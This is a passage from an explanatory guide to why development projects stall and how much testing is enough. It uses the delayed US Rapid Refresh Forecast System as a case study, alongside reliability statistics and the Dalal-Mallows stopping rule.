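Most of this evidence consists of simulations and case studies from construction, manufacturing and chip design, but some concerns software. Lyneis cites Cooper and Mullen's 1993 survey of work quality in 21 commercial and defence software projects. In *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, Rahmandad draws on case studies at a large software firm and describes an "adaptation trap", in which a firm sensibly adjusts its workload but can't yet see how much attention its released products will need, and ends up firefighting. Rahmandad and Weiss extend this kind of modelling to overlapping software releases in *Dynamics of concurrent software development* (2009).

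Fixes are harder to contain in machine learning than in a building, because retraining can change any forecast. Retraining also corrects many cases at once, so counting individual fixes works poorly. A team can instead divide the number of cases a new version breaks by the number it corrects. That ratio was about 0.5 when Yan and colleagues moved from a small image classifier to a larger one. The arithmetic of *p* still applies to this ratio, but the thresholds from the engineering simulations may not.

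### Four causes that look alike

The remedy for a stalled project depends on the cause, but stalled projects all look much the same from outside. The team is working hard and the release date keeps being pushed back.

| Cause | Sign in the records | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes break other things | Cases that used to pass now fail, and old faults reopen | Make smaller changes, slow down, and separate the parts of the system |
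| The design can't meet the criterion | The same symptom returns after different fixes, and the score levels off too low | Change the design or the data, or restrict the system's use |
| The criteria keep growing | Old faults stay fixed, but new requirements add work as fast as the team completes it | Fix the list for this release and date every addition |
| The tests are too noisy | The score goes up and down without a trend, even when nothing has changed | Add cases or average several runs before changing anything |

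When a new failure appears, the team should run the same case on earlier versions. If one of them passes, a later change caused the failure, but if they all fail, the fault was already part of the undiscovered rework. This check matters when the team begins an adversarial search, because the number of known faults may jump even though the fixes are sound.

To check whether the design is limiting the system, the team can make the task artificially easy. For the flood system, it could replay old storms using the rain that fell instead of the rain forecast. If the warnings then come in time, the rain forecast is holding the system back, and further work on the river model may achieve little. If they are still late, the problem lies elsewhere. The team could also train a throwaway copy on the floods the system keeps missing. If the copy still misses them, it probably lacks the necessary inputs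 or is too simple.

**Moving targets.** A project can stall when its requirements grow during the work. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island had an approved design before a new rule required supports for all pipes, so engineers had to design and install them during construction. A team can recognise this problem by measuring progress against both its original list of criteria and its current one. If it meets 70%, then 80%, then 90% of the original criteria while progress on the current list stays at 70%, its fixes are working. A newly discovered hazard that could kill people should still block release, but some other additions can wait for the next version.

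**Noise.** Suppose two versions of the flood system are equally good but give different results on six of the 52 floods, with each version equally likely to be right on any of the six. The new version then has a 34% chance of scoring at least two floods better than the old one, and the same chance of scoring at least two worse. A team that reacts to every such drop will spend time fixing faults that don't exist, and may create real ones. It can estimate the noise by retraining the unchanged system five times and comparing the scores.

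### What to count each week

In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed how long software tasks took from opening to completion, using over 55,000 observations from 216 organisations. They caution against relying on such measures of speed. Counting a team's fixes or timing them also does not show whether a fix created another fault.

Four measures are more useful:

- *New faults per fix*: failures that began with a recent change, divided by the number of fixes.
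- *Faults reopened*: cases that fail again after the team has marked them as fixed.
- *Recurrence of the same symptom*: different cases that fail in the same way, such as late warnings whenever the river rises fast.
- *Change in the main score per cycle*: the gain on the measure used in the release criterion, compared with the variation from retraining alone.

Here is an invented log for the flood team, which starts with 40 open faults. The fifth column is the sum of new and reopened faults, so it estimates *p*.

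| Week | Fixes | New faults from fixes | Reopened | New and reopened per fix | Faults still open | Timely warnings in 40 floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 33 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.42 | 26 | 32 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0.64 | 21 | 33 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0.88 | 19 | 33 |
| 5 | 18 | 13 | 5 | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 6 | 1.11 | 21 | 32 |

The score stopped improving after week 3, and by week 6 each fix was creating more than one new fault. The team still made more fixes in each of the last two weeks than in any earlier week.

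Weekly figures vary, so adding up several weeks is safer. Ford and Taylor warn that their simulated managers had perfectly smooth data, and that real managers must check that a change in trend is more than the usual variation in progress reports. Over weeks 3 to 6, the team made 66 fixes and got 61 new or reopened faults, a ratio of 0.92. At that ratio, clearing the 21 open faults would take about 277 fixes, or more than 15 weeks at the present pace. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the ratio is still rising and the log omits faults that nobody has found.

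The team should decide in advance when it will stop and diagnose the problem. A reasonable trigger might be a ratio above 0.8 over four weeks, or four cycles without a gain larger than the variation from retraining. These thresholds are judgement calls, and a team with slow tests may want to stop sooner. In this log, the ratio suggests that fixes are breaking other things. The team could go back to the version from week 3, which tied for the best score and has fewer side effects from hurried changes, then reapply the later fixes one at a time and keep only those that pass the regression suite.

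## A forecasting system that stalled: the US Rapid Refresh Forecast System

The Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) is a weather model that the US National Weather Service (NWS) put into use in early November 2026, nearly two years later than it had planned in 2023. For most of its development, the model forecast thunderstorms that were too strong. Its developers tried a series of corrections before they concluded that the fault was in the part that computes air motion. *Mitigation Efforts to Address Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) v1 Dynamical Core* (Carley, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of this work, written by people who had developed the model or helped to evaluate it.

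### What RRFS forecasts and what it had to match

RRFS covers North America with grid cells 3 km wide, small enough to represent individual thunderstorms. Every hour it produces a new forecast of rain, snow, wind, temperature and smoke for at least the next 18 hours, and four times a day the forecast runs to 84 hours. Forecasters use models of this kind to warn the public about flash floods and severe storms. Pilots depended on one of the models that RRFS replaced. According to AVweb's *NWS Discontinues Traditional Winds Aloft Forecast Tables*, they used its wind and temperature tables to work out flight times and fuel.

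The NWS wanted one system to take over from a whole collection of regional models, which were expensive to maintain. Pyle, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *The Current State of NOAA's Rapid Refresh Forecast System*, still presented this as the plan in August 2023. Three of the older systems were the main baselines:

- The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) produces a single forecast every hour. Forecasters rely on it heavily for storms.
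- The High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF) combines forecasts from several models into an ensemble.
- The North American Mesoscale model (NAM) is older and includes 3 km versions for parts of the country.

Developers last upgraded NAM in 2017, HRRR in 2020 and HREF in 2021, and then worked together on RRFS, so every delay to RRFS left forecasters relying longer on models that nobody was improving.

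The project required RRFS to be at least as good as HRRR and the 3 km versions of NAM, and its ensemble to be at least as good as HREF. The team would judge this by statistical scores, expert analysis, the range of products and the level of service. It was right to compare the new system with the old ones, but the criteria didn't specify any kind of weather in which RRFS had to do well, or what should happen if it did well in winter and badly in summer, which is what happened.

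### The choice of core in 2016

A weather model has a *dynamical core*, which calculates how air moves, and a set of *physics* routines for processes such as the formation of raindrops. In 2016 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the NWS, chose FV3, a core from its own Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), for its next global model. Work on RRFS began soon afterwards, with the same core.

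A rival core in the 2016 tests, the Model for Prediction Across Scales (MPAS), needed about twice as much computing as FV3. Those tests used global forecasts, and FV3 owed much of its speed to the long time steps it could take with cells at least 12 km wide. With 3 km cells, FV3 needs shorter steps, because strong updraughts can otherwise squeeze its layers of air together until the model crashes. In 2023, Carley and colleagues compared the two cores under the conditions in which RRFS would run and found that FV3's speed advantage had almost disappeared. A 48-hour forecast for the United States took 2 hours 46 minutes with FV3 and 2 hours 56 minutes with MPAS, which used slightly more grid points.

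FV3 also lacked several features that a regional model needs, including a way to run on only part of the globe. Adding each one took the team two to three years.

### Storms that were too strong, too large and too wet

NOAA tries out experimental models in *testbeds*, where forecasters and researchers use them on each day's weather and rate the results. One testbed runs for five weeks each spring and concentrates on severe storms, while another covers heavy rain in summer. Statistical scores supplement the ratings. For a given amount of rain, such as 25 mm in three hours, two common ones are

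frequency bias = places where the model forecast that much rain / places where it fell

threat score = correct places / (correct places + misses + false alarms)

A frequency bias of 2 means the model forecast heavy rain in twice as many places as received it. A bias of 1 is ideal, but a model can achieve it with every storm in the wrong place, so testers also need the threat score. From April to August 2023, RRFS did worse than HRRR on both frequency bias and a version of the threat score adjusted for hits that occur by chance.

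The problem had been visible since at least 2018, when the spring testbed found that models built on FV3 forecast too many storms and made them too intense. In summer 2020, FV3 models forecast more than 75 mm of rain in an hour for nearly every small, isolated storm. One participant complained that this made it hard to tell everyday storms from organised threats. In 2021, the highest rain rates in forecasts from an early version of RRFS averaged roughly 900 to 1,500 mm an hour, while HRRR's averaged about 200 mm an hour, in line with radar estimates. The summer testbed's organisers concluded that NOAA had to deal with the bias before putting RRFS into use.

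The 2022 results looked much better. When participants rated forecasts without knowing which model had produced them, RRFS came closer to HRRR than any other experimental model had in earlier years. It did worse in 2023, partly because that spring had many days with little large-scale forcing and little change of wind with height, the conditions in which RRFS does worst. The team had also begun feeding radar data into the model, and its forecasts for the first hour now contained many storms that didn't exist. Yearly ratings reflect changes in the weather as well as changes in the model, so part of the apparent progress in 2022 may have been luck.

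### Thirteen attempted fixes

Carley and colleagues list 13 changes the team considered or tried, seven to the core and six to the physics. In the table, *damping* means deliberately weakening small-scale motion to keep the calculation stable.

| Change | Effect | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Less smoothing of horizontal motion | Storms moved too fast and became even stronger | No |
| A new way of moving water through the air | More excess rain | No |
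| Damping aimed more narrowly at the smallest scales | Better storm shapes and rain forecasts, but not enough | Yes |
| Weaker damping near the ground | Promising in simplified tests, no significant effect on real forecasts | No |
| Weaker damping of rotation and vertical motion | Ended frequent crashes; no significant change in rain bias | Yes |
| Shorter time steps | Better rain forecasts at a higher computing cost | Yes |
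| A corrected calculation of vertical motion | Removed false sinking air above storms; rain unchanged | Yes |
| Cloud calculations two or three times per step | Higher cost, no improvement in rain bias | No |
| A new method for falling rain and ice | Allowed longer steps but made rain forecasts worse | No |
| Slower condensation | Less excess rain, but other forecasts got worse | No |
| A cap on heating inside clouds | Weaker storms, still too widespread | No |
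| Delayed adjustment of humidity in clouds | Too little rain in another FV3 model | No |
| A separate formula for deep storms | Fewer false alarms; remaining storms still too strong and too large | Yes |

The team kept five changes, and three of them clearly improved the rain forecasts. The last one is an unusual choice for a model with a 3 km grid, which should be able to simulate large storms directly. It also introduced a fault, too much light rain.

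Two of the rejected changes could have reduced the bias, but without fixing its cause. Slowing condensation had an effect only when it cut condensation by 40 to 65%, which made forecasts of temperature and other conditions worse. The cap on heating came from early versions of HRRR, which used it to stop the model from crashing. Using it to hide a bias had no scientific justification, and the storms would still have covered too large an area.

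GFDL suggested several of the changes, including two that the team kept. Under a plan agreed in October 2022, GFDL's busy staff tested ideas in their own model, C-SHiELD, instead of working directly on RRFS. The RRFS developers still valued their advice.

The same symptom kept returning after different fixes, which suggests that the design can't meet the criterion. The number of new faults per fix can't be calculated from the record, because Carley and colleagues describe the effect of each change but don't log the faults it caused.

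### How the team isolated the cause

Researchers at the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), another part of NOAA, first compared thousands of storms in HRRR and RRFS forecasts. RRFS had stronger and deeper updraughts, and its large storms (at the 90th percentile) covered twice the area of those in HRRR. The two models used nearly the same physics, but each was too complex for anyone to trace the cause of the difference.

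The researchers therefore simulated a *squall line*, a row of thunderstorms, in a much simpler setting. They used a stripped-down version of FV3 and two models that already had a good record with storms: WRF, on which HRRR is based, and CM1, a research model. All three started with the same atmospheric conditions and a row of seven warm air bubbles. They used the same basic rain routine and no other physics, and ran for up to six hours on a 3 km grid.

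FV3 still produced the largest storms. At the 90th percentile they covered 40 to 50% more area than in the other two models, and a significant number of grid points received over 150 mm of rain. The differences were greatest when the wind changed little with height. This is common in summer in the southeastern United States, where RRFS had its worst bias. The simulations included no complicated physics that could have caused the differences between the models. Such simulations can't be checked against a real storm, so the experiment alone can't prove which model is right, but the radar comparisons show that FV3's storms are wrong.

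#### Why the grid matters

The likely explanation starts with where each model stores the wind. On a *C-grid*, which WRF, CM1 and MPAS use, each edge of a cell holds the wind blowing across it. FV3 behaves much like a *D-grid*, where each edge holds the wind blowing along it. A D-grid suits large rotating weather systems, but a thunderstorm depends on air flowing together near the ground and spreading out at the top. *An opportunity to grow the UFS community and the RRFS* (Carley, Alexander and Wicker, 2024) explains that a D-grid represents such motion at only about half the resolution.

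A simplified calculation shows what goes wrong. Air accelerates in response to differences in pressure *p* between neighbouring cells of width Δ*x*. The simplest formulas are

C-grid: (*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ) / Δ*x*

D-grid: (*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ₋₁) / 2Δ*x*

If an error makes the pressure alternate between 1,000 and 1,002 hectopascals from cell to cell, the C-grid formula uses the difference between neighbouring cells, which is 2 hectopascals, and the resulting force helps to break up the pattern. The D-grid formula uses the difference between cells two apart, which is zero, so the pattern stays in place. FV3 uses a more accurate version of the D-grid formula that has the same weakness.

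FV3 therefore needs strong damping to remove these zigzags, with a coefficient about ten times that of MPAS. Carley and colleagues argue that the damping widens updraughts. A wide updraught mixes less with the drier air around it, so it stays warmer, rises faster and produces more rain.

They tested the idea by changing the damping in both models. When they cut FV3's damping to a tenth, its updraughts weakened and its rain decreased, but small-scale noise built up, which in real forecasts would often crash the model. When they added FV3's damping to CM1, the updraughts strengthened as predicted, but the rain decreased slightly when it should have increased. They attribute this to CM1's finer treatment of the same motion and were still investigating. The evidence that damping is the mechanism is therefore good but incomplete.

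#### Swapping the core in real forecasts

The case against the core as a whole is stronger. In the 2023 spring testbed, NSSL ran three versions of a model based on MPAS. One started from RRFS's initial conditions and used nearly the same physics, plus an extra routine for shallow clouds. It forecast storms considerably better than RRFS did. The three FV3 models in the test each used different physics, and they received the lowest ratings.

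An earlier swap had suggested the same conclusion. In 2019 a NOAA laboratory ran FV3 with the starting data and physics of a new version of HRRR, and testbed participants rated it notably lower than HRRR. The comparison was weak evidence because the forecasts were available only late in the experiment and HRRR's settings changed during it. Repeating it in 2020 without these problems might have saved the team years of adjusting the physics, though MPAS was not yet running in the testbed as an alternative.

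The note contains no reply from FV3's developers at GFDL, which did not respond to a request to review it. Their work on C-SHiELD comes closest to a counterargument, because delaying the humidity adjustment in that model helped to reduce excess rain without replacing the core. But C-SHiELD then forecast too little heavy rain and was one of the two worst models for severe storms in the 2023 spring testbed. An independent review by core specialists would have been valuable because two of the note's eight authors worked at NSSL, which ran the MPAS forecasts.

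### The decision to stop

After seeing the MPAS results, NOAA's leaders asked for the study that became the December 2023 note. Carley and colleagues concluded that RRFS's storm forecasts had "reached an asymptote", meaning that further adjustments would bring little improvement. They recommended that:

- development of version 1 end after an evaluation near the end of March 2024
- RRFS go into use in early 2025 if it passed
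- HRRR stay in service, so that forecasters would still have its storm forecasts
- version 2 use MPAS.

They considered repairing FV3 instead, which would have meant changing its grid, its treatment of vertical layers and the way it takes in results from the physics.

| | Repair FV3 | Replace it with MPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 5 years | About 3.5 years |
| Cost, excluding computing | $14.2 million | $8.97 million |
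| Share of cost for final integration and testing | $4 million | $6 million |
| Main risk | Storms might still be wrong | NOAA would have to maintain two cores |

These are rough estimates by people who favoured replacement. They are at least plausible, since an earlier NOAA overhaul that included a change of grid took four years and cost about $8 million.

Keeping HRRR was as important as the stopping date. RRFS already forecast winter upper-air temperatures better than HRRR, and it brought hourly high-resolution forecasts to places that had lacked them, such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Keeping HRRR for storms meant the NWS could offer these benefits before solving the storm problem. Other services also depended on HRRR, including NOAA's new forecasts of aircraft icing and turbulence, as FOX Weather's *NOAA launches new weather forecast system to improve air travel safety* reports.

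Nobody had fixed the stopping date before testing began, however, so it was not a stopping rule. It came more than five years into development, and only after an alternative had performed well.

Last-minute changes still caused trouble. A NOAA change log shows that on 12 March 2024 the team reduced how often it updated the random disturbances that make the ensemble's forecasts differ from one another. Several forecasts failed, so the team partly reversed the change on 16 March. After another failure, it increased the frequency again on 20 March.

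### Evaluation and launch

RRFS missed its early 2025 date and went through another evaluation that year. In a June 2026 presentation, *RRFS/REFS Webinar*, Pyle reports that RRFS was comparable to the existing models for most conditions and good at placing severe storms. But it still started some storms too early or made them too intense, forecast too much rain in heavy downpours, and overestimated the extent of low cloud and poor visibility. The NWS nevertheless approved it for use.

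In the spring testbeds of 2025 and 2026, participants gave blinded ratings out of 10 to HREF and to the RRFS ensemble, called REFS. The 2025 averages lay between 5.6 and 7.0. In one set of 2026 ratings for the first day's forecasts, HREF scored 6.22 and REFS 6.23. In the other, HREF scored 6.21 and REFS 5.89. These ratings suggest that REFS is close to HREF for severe storms, but they hardly show that it is better. REFS also still relies partly on an older model, HRRR, which supplies two of its 14 forecasts for the mainland. Carley and colleagues had found that adding HRRR brought the ensemble close to HREF's performance.

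The 2025 evaluation identified two faults that the team fixed while the launch was delayed. The model made the Great Salt Lake and other western lakes too large, and it made the air near the ground too moist in deserts. The second fault mattered for fire warnings, which depend on how dry the air is. To show the improvement in moisture, Pyle compares an old forecast made 12 hours ahead with a new one made six hours ahead. The shorter forecast would probably have been better even without the fix, so the comparison is weak evidence that the fix worked.

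The launch date then moved twice. On 2 June 2026, the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) and RRFS Ensemble Forecast* (2026) set the launch for 31 August and scheduled a test data feed for users from 7 July. At a public webinar on 25 June, a user pointed out that the feed was already late and asked whether the launch would move to leave time for testing. The National Weather Service's *Webinar Notes* (2026) record that the agency changed the schedule in response. On 6 July it moved the feed to 11 August and the launch to 6 October, which kept the testing period at eight weeks.

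RRFS did not start on 6 October either. AVweb reports that the NWS retired the wind tables on 3 November, following NAM's shutdown. Under the July notice, RRFS would start the day NAM stopped, so it launched on 3 November or shortly before. WLRN's *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* also reported the replacement that week. A Florida meteorologist told the station that the loss of NAM was mainly sentimental, since the model had exaggerated rain and cloud.

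Some users had asked the NWS to run both models side by side for a full summer and winter. The NWS replied that it lacked the computing power and bandwidth, and that trial data from RRFS had been available for over a year. It also acknowledged that RRFS probably does worse than NAM when cold air gets trapped against the Appalachians, though nobody had studied this thoroughly. On average, RRFS forecasts rain and snow better than NAM.

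### Which delays came from testing and fixing

| Period | What happened | Cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to about 2019 | The team made FV3 usable for regional forecasts | Capabilities that the new core lacked |
| About 2019 to March 2024 | Repeated attempts to correct the storms, alongside other development | Partly test-and-fix cycles |
| Early 2025 to 31 August 2026 | Another evaluation, approval and two late fixes | Not explained |
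| 31 August to 6 October 2026 | The test feed was late and the launch moved with it | Users needed time to test; the reason for the late feed is not explained |
| 6 October to early November 2026 | The NWS postponed the launch again | Not explained |

The second period is the stall, but it is unclear how many months of delay it caused. Carley and colleagues don't date most of the fixes or give an original launch date, and the team was building other parts of the system at the same time. For the third period, Pyle mentions "implementation delays" without giving a cause. He describes the two fixes as a use of that time, which suggests they didn't cause the delay. Neither AVweb nor WLRN gives a reason for the final postponement.

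NOAA also announced in July 2026 that it would move its forecast computing to Google's cloud by December 2027, according to MeriTalk's *NOAA Moves Weather Prediction Supercomputing to Google Cloud*. Pyle says old models are being retired partly because they are hard to move to new computers, but neither source links the cloud move to the delays.

The storm bias remains in version 1. NOAA has been running MPAS with physics like HRRR's since May 2024 (Dowell, 2024, *MPAS dev1 change log*), and Pyle calls early results from the new RRFS encouraging. The NWS hopes to put at least part of that version into use in 2028. It will then retire HRRR if the new system performs at least as well "overall", with no single benchmark to meet. Under this criterion, good results in other weather could again offset poor forecasts of summer storms, so the team would do well to set a separate minimum for storms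 before testing the new version.

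## How much testing is enough

Nobody on the RRFS project had decided in advance when testing would end. To set a stopping rule, a team has to know how much a run of successful tests proves and when another day of testing costs more than it saves. Simple formulas exist for both, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold in real projects.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is

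(1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that fails one time in a hundred will pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence that it does any better. By the usual convention, testers rule out only those failure rates that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

*n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small failure rate *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

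| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The flood team required the system to give enough warning in all ten of the largest main-river floods. A system that meets this criterion could still fail in a quarter of such floods. The criterion is worth keeping because it will often expose a bad system, but it can't show that a system is good. The team also required the screen to show a fault in all 50 simulated gauge failures. This criterion is easier to strengthen, by simulating more failures. If real gauges fail six times a year, a system that passes all 50 tests could still miss a failure about every three years, while one that passes 300 could miss one about every 17 years.

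The calculation still works if a few tests fail. With one failure the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, with two 6.3 and with three 7.8, so a team that sees one failure needs about 47,000 tests to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. But it has to choose the number of tests beforehand. If it plans 30,000 tests and extends the run to 47,000 only after seeing a failure, a system that fails exactly once in 10,000 uses will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Starting again with a new version after each failed run is worse. If ten versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, there is a 40% chance that at least one will complete 30,000 tests without a failure.

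Modest claims need far fewer tests. The duty officer warned too late in seven of 40 floods, or 17.5%, and 16 floods without a late warning would be enough to show that a new system does better. The new system in the example was late in four of the 40. Its true rate could be as high as 21%, so the team can't yet say with 95% confidence that it beats the officer's 17.5%, although it is probably still the better choice.

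### When tests count for less

A flood system that forecasts hourly makes 30,000 forecasts in under three and a half years, but that period may contain only a dozen floods. Forecasts from consecutive hours of one storm tend to be right or wrong together. For late warnings, *n* is therefore closer to 12 than to 30,000, and at *n* = 12 the upper bound is 22%.

The tests must also resemble real use, with common and rare conditions in their usual proportions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A hospital therefore can't treat another hospital's clean record as evidence of how reliable the system will be in its own wards. A team also can't count its stress tests toward the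 total, because they don't match the conditions of real use.

Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing more as an aid to debugging than as a way to measure reliability. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, so unlike a bridge, it may survive a heavy load and then fail under a lighter one. For example, a flood system that copes with a record storm may still fail in ordinary rain when a gauge sticks.

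The count of clean tests applies only to the version tested. If the team fixes a fault after 20,000 clean tests, the repaired system has not yet passed any. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. Some of the old evidence may still apply after a change to one hand-written rule, but much less after retraining.

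Somebody must also recognise each failure. If the checkers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone can't show the very low failure rates that some systems need. One is Littlewood and Strigini's. The other comes from NASA, where Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait:

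| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Requirements like this are more reasonable than they look. Airliner rules called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that this still leaves a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that such requirements prompted their original paper.

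Failures usually become rarer as developers remove bugs, so a team could instead use a *reliability growth model* to extrapolate that trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. According to the trend fitted to the first program, each bug removed cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level, and the rate would reach the required level after 23 bugs. By then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that a trend fitted to a handful of bugs continues unchanged until failures are billions of times rarer.

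Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer knows nothing beforehand and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a further billion failure-free hours, testers must first observe a billion hours without failure.

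Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight system that reads ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing. A system that reads one input an hour would need 32 years, and one that reads one a month would need only 16 days. The flood system is also slow. If a simulated storm takes a second to run, a computer can run 30,000 of them in about eight hours, so testers are short of realistic storms, not computing time. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also need time to check each answer.

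Most predictive systems don't need such extreme reliability. A few hundred patients with sepsis are enough to find out whether an alert misses a third of cases.

### Adding other evidence

A Bayesian observer can also use evidence from outside the test. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's method, the observer's earlier belief counts as *b* hours of clean running. After *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure, the median time to the next failure is

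*b* + *t*₀

If an observer already believes that a system's median time to failure is a million hours, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure raises that estimate to 1,001,000 hours. The test adds only 0.1%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier belief.

A developer's track record can't easily justify a belief that strong. If nobody knows beforehand how often a development method works, and it has worked on all *n* past projects, the chance that it works on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, so the next product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it treats the new project as just like the old ones.

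*Conservative Bayesian* methods require fewer assumptions. The assessor commits to one or two statements and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose experts are 95% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and it then passes 1,000 tests. In the worst case consistent with the experts' belief, there was a 95% chance before testing that the failure rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance that it was about 1 in 900. The higher rate is bad enough to matter, but a system with that rate still has a one-in-three chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

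Weighting the two possibilities by how well they explain the clean record gives a 1.2 in 10,000 chance that the next use fails. If the experts are only 50% sure, the worst-case chance rises to 3.8 in 10,000. An assessor who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would get about 10 in 10,000. The large improvement depends on the experts' confidence, so someone has to justify the 95%. More testing can't bring the estimate below 1 in 10,000, because the worst case assumes the system is never better than that.

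Using two systems also reduces risk, but by less than it seems. Suppose a fifth of floods are hard to forecast. One system misses 40% of these and 2.5% of the rest, or 10% overall, and a second system, built separately, has the same miss rates. If their errors were unrelated, both systems would miss 1% of floods. Because both miss more of the hard floods, they both miss about 3%, even if they have no fault in common. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs did improve reliability, but by much less than they would have if their failures had been independent.

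Engineers can also limit how much depends on the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety mechanism. That limit is about the lowest failure rate that 30,000 tests without a failure can support. In the flood example, a second officer who reads the gauges provides some protection against a bad forecast, but not against a frozen gauge, which would mislead both the officer and the system.

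Guidelines for airliner software instead set no numerical limit on software errors, because no method could confirm that the software met one. They relied on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini object that this provides far less assurance than is needed. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all cases. Developers who merely follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

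### When another day of testing stops paying

The bounds so far concern the finished system. While a team is still finding and fixing faults, it also has to decide when to stop looking. Dalal and Mallows published a rule for this in 1988, and an online note named after their paper, *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, explains its simplest form. The rule uses five quantities:

- *f*, the cost of a day's testing, including the cost of delaying release
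- *c*, the extra cost of a fault found after release instead of before
- *m*, the rate per day at which testing reveals each remaining fault
- *t*, the days of testing so far
- *k*, the faults found so far.

If *r* faults remain, another day of testing will find about *mr* of them and save *cmr*. The day is worth its cost as long as *cmr* is greater than *f*, so the team should stop when

*r* ≤ *f*/(*cm*)

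The team doesn't know *r*, but it can estimate it. If every fault has the same discovery rate, testing should have found a share 1 − e^(−*mt*) of all faults by day *t*. Having found *k*, the team can expect about *k*/(e^(*mt*) − 1) to remain. Putting this in place of *r* and rearranging gives the rule: stop as soon as

(*f*/*c*) × (e^(*mt*) − 1)/*m* ≥ *k*

Suppose a system has 100 faults, *m* is 0.05 a day, and a fault found after release costs as much as ten days of testing, so *f*/*c* is 0.1. Under the rule, testing stops when *r* falls to 0.1/0.05 = 2. This happens when e^(−0.05*t*) = 2/100, so *t* is about 78 days. The next table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

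| Change | Testing stops near day | Expected faults left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 2 |
| Missed faults cost twice as much | 92 | 1 |
| Missed faults cost 50 times as much | 156 | 0.04 |
| Discovery rate is half as high | 129 | 4 |

A rough guess at the cost is often good enough, because doubling the cost adds only 14 days of testing. An error in the discovery rate matters more. The team has to estimate that rate from the dates on which it found faults, and should update the estimate as testing continues.

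The cost of delay in *f* should include any harm that the old system does while the new one waits for release.

The note illustrates the rule with simulated data on 1,250 bugs. When a day of testing cost five times as much as a missed bug, the rule stopped testing after 82 days. Testing had found 989 bugs by then, and the prediction that 261 remained was almost exactly right. This is a weak check because the author generated the data from the rule's own assumptions. The author also says that real fixes often create new bugs, which the rule ignores.

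### Faults that hardly ever appear

With missed faults 50 times costlier, only 0.04 faults should remain under the rule. This is too optimistic, because real faults differ greatly in how often they cause errors, and testing finds the frequent ones first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1984 study by Adams of several large software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

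Suppose 90 of the 100 faults have the discovery rate of 0.05 a day, but the other ten have a rate of only 0.0005. The team doesn't know this and applies the rule as if all 100 had a rate of 0.05. It stops near day 155, when it has found nearly all the common faults and probably at most one of the rare ones. The team expects 0.04 faults to remain, but more than nine do. If the system meets the same conditions in use as in testing, one or two of them will appear in the first year.

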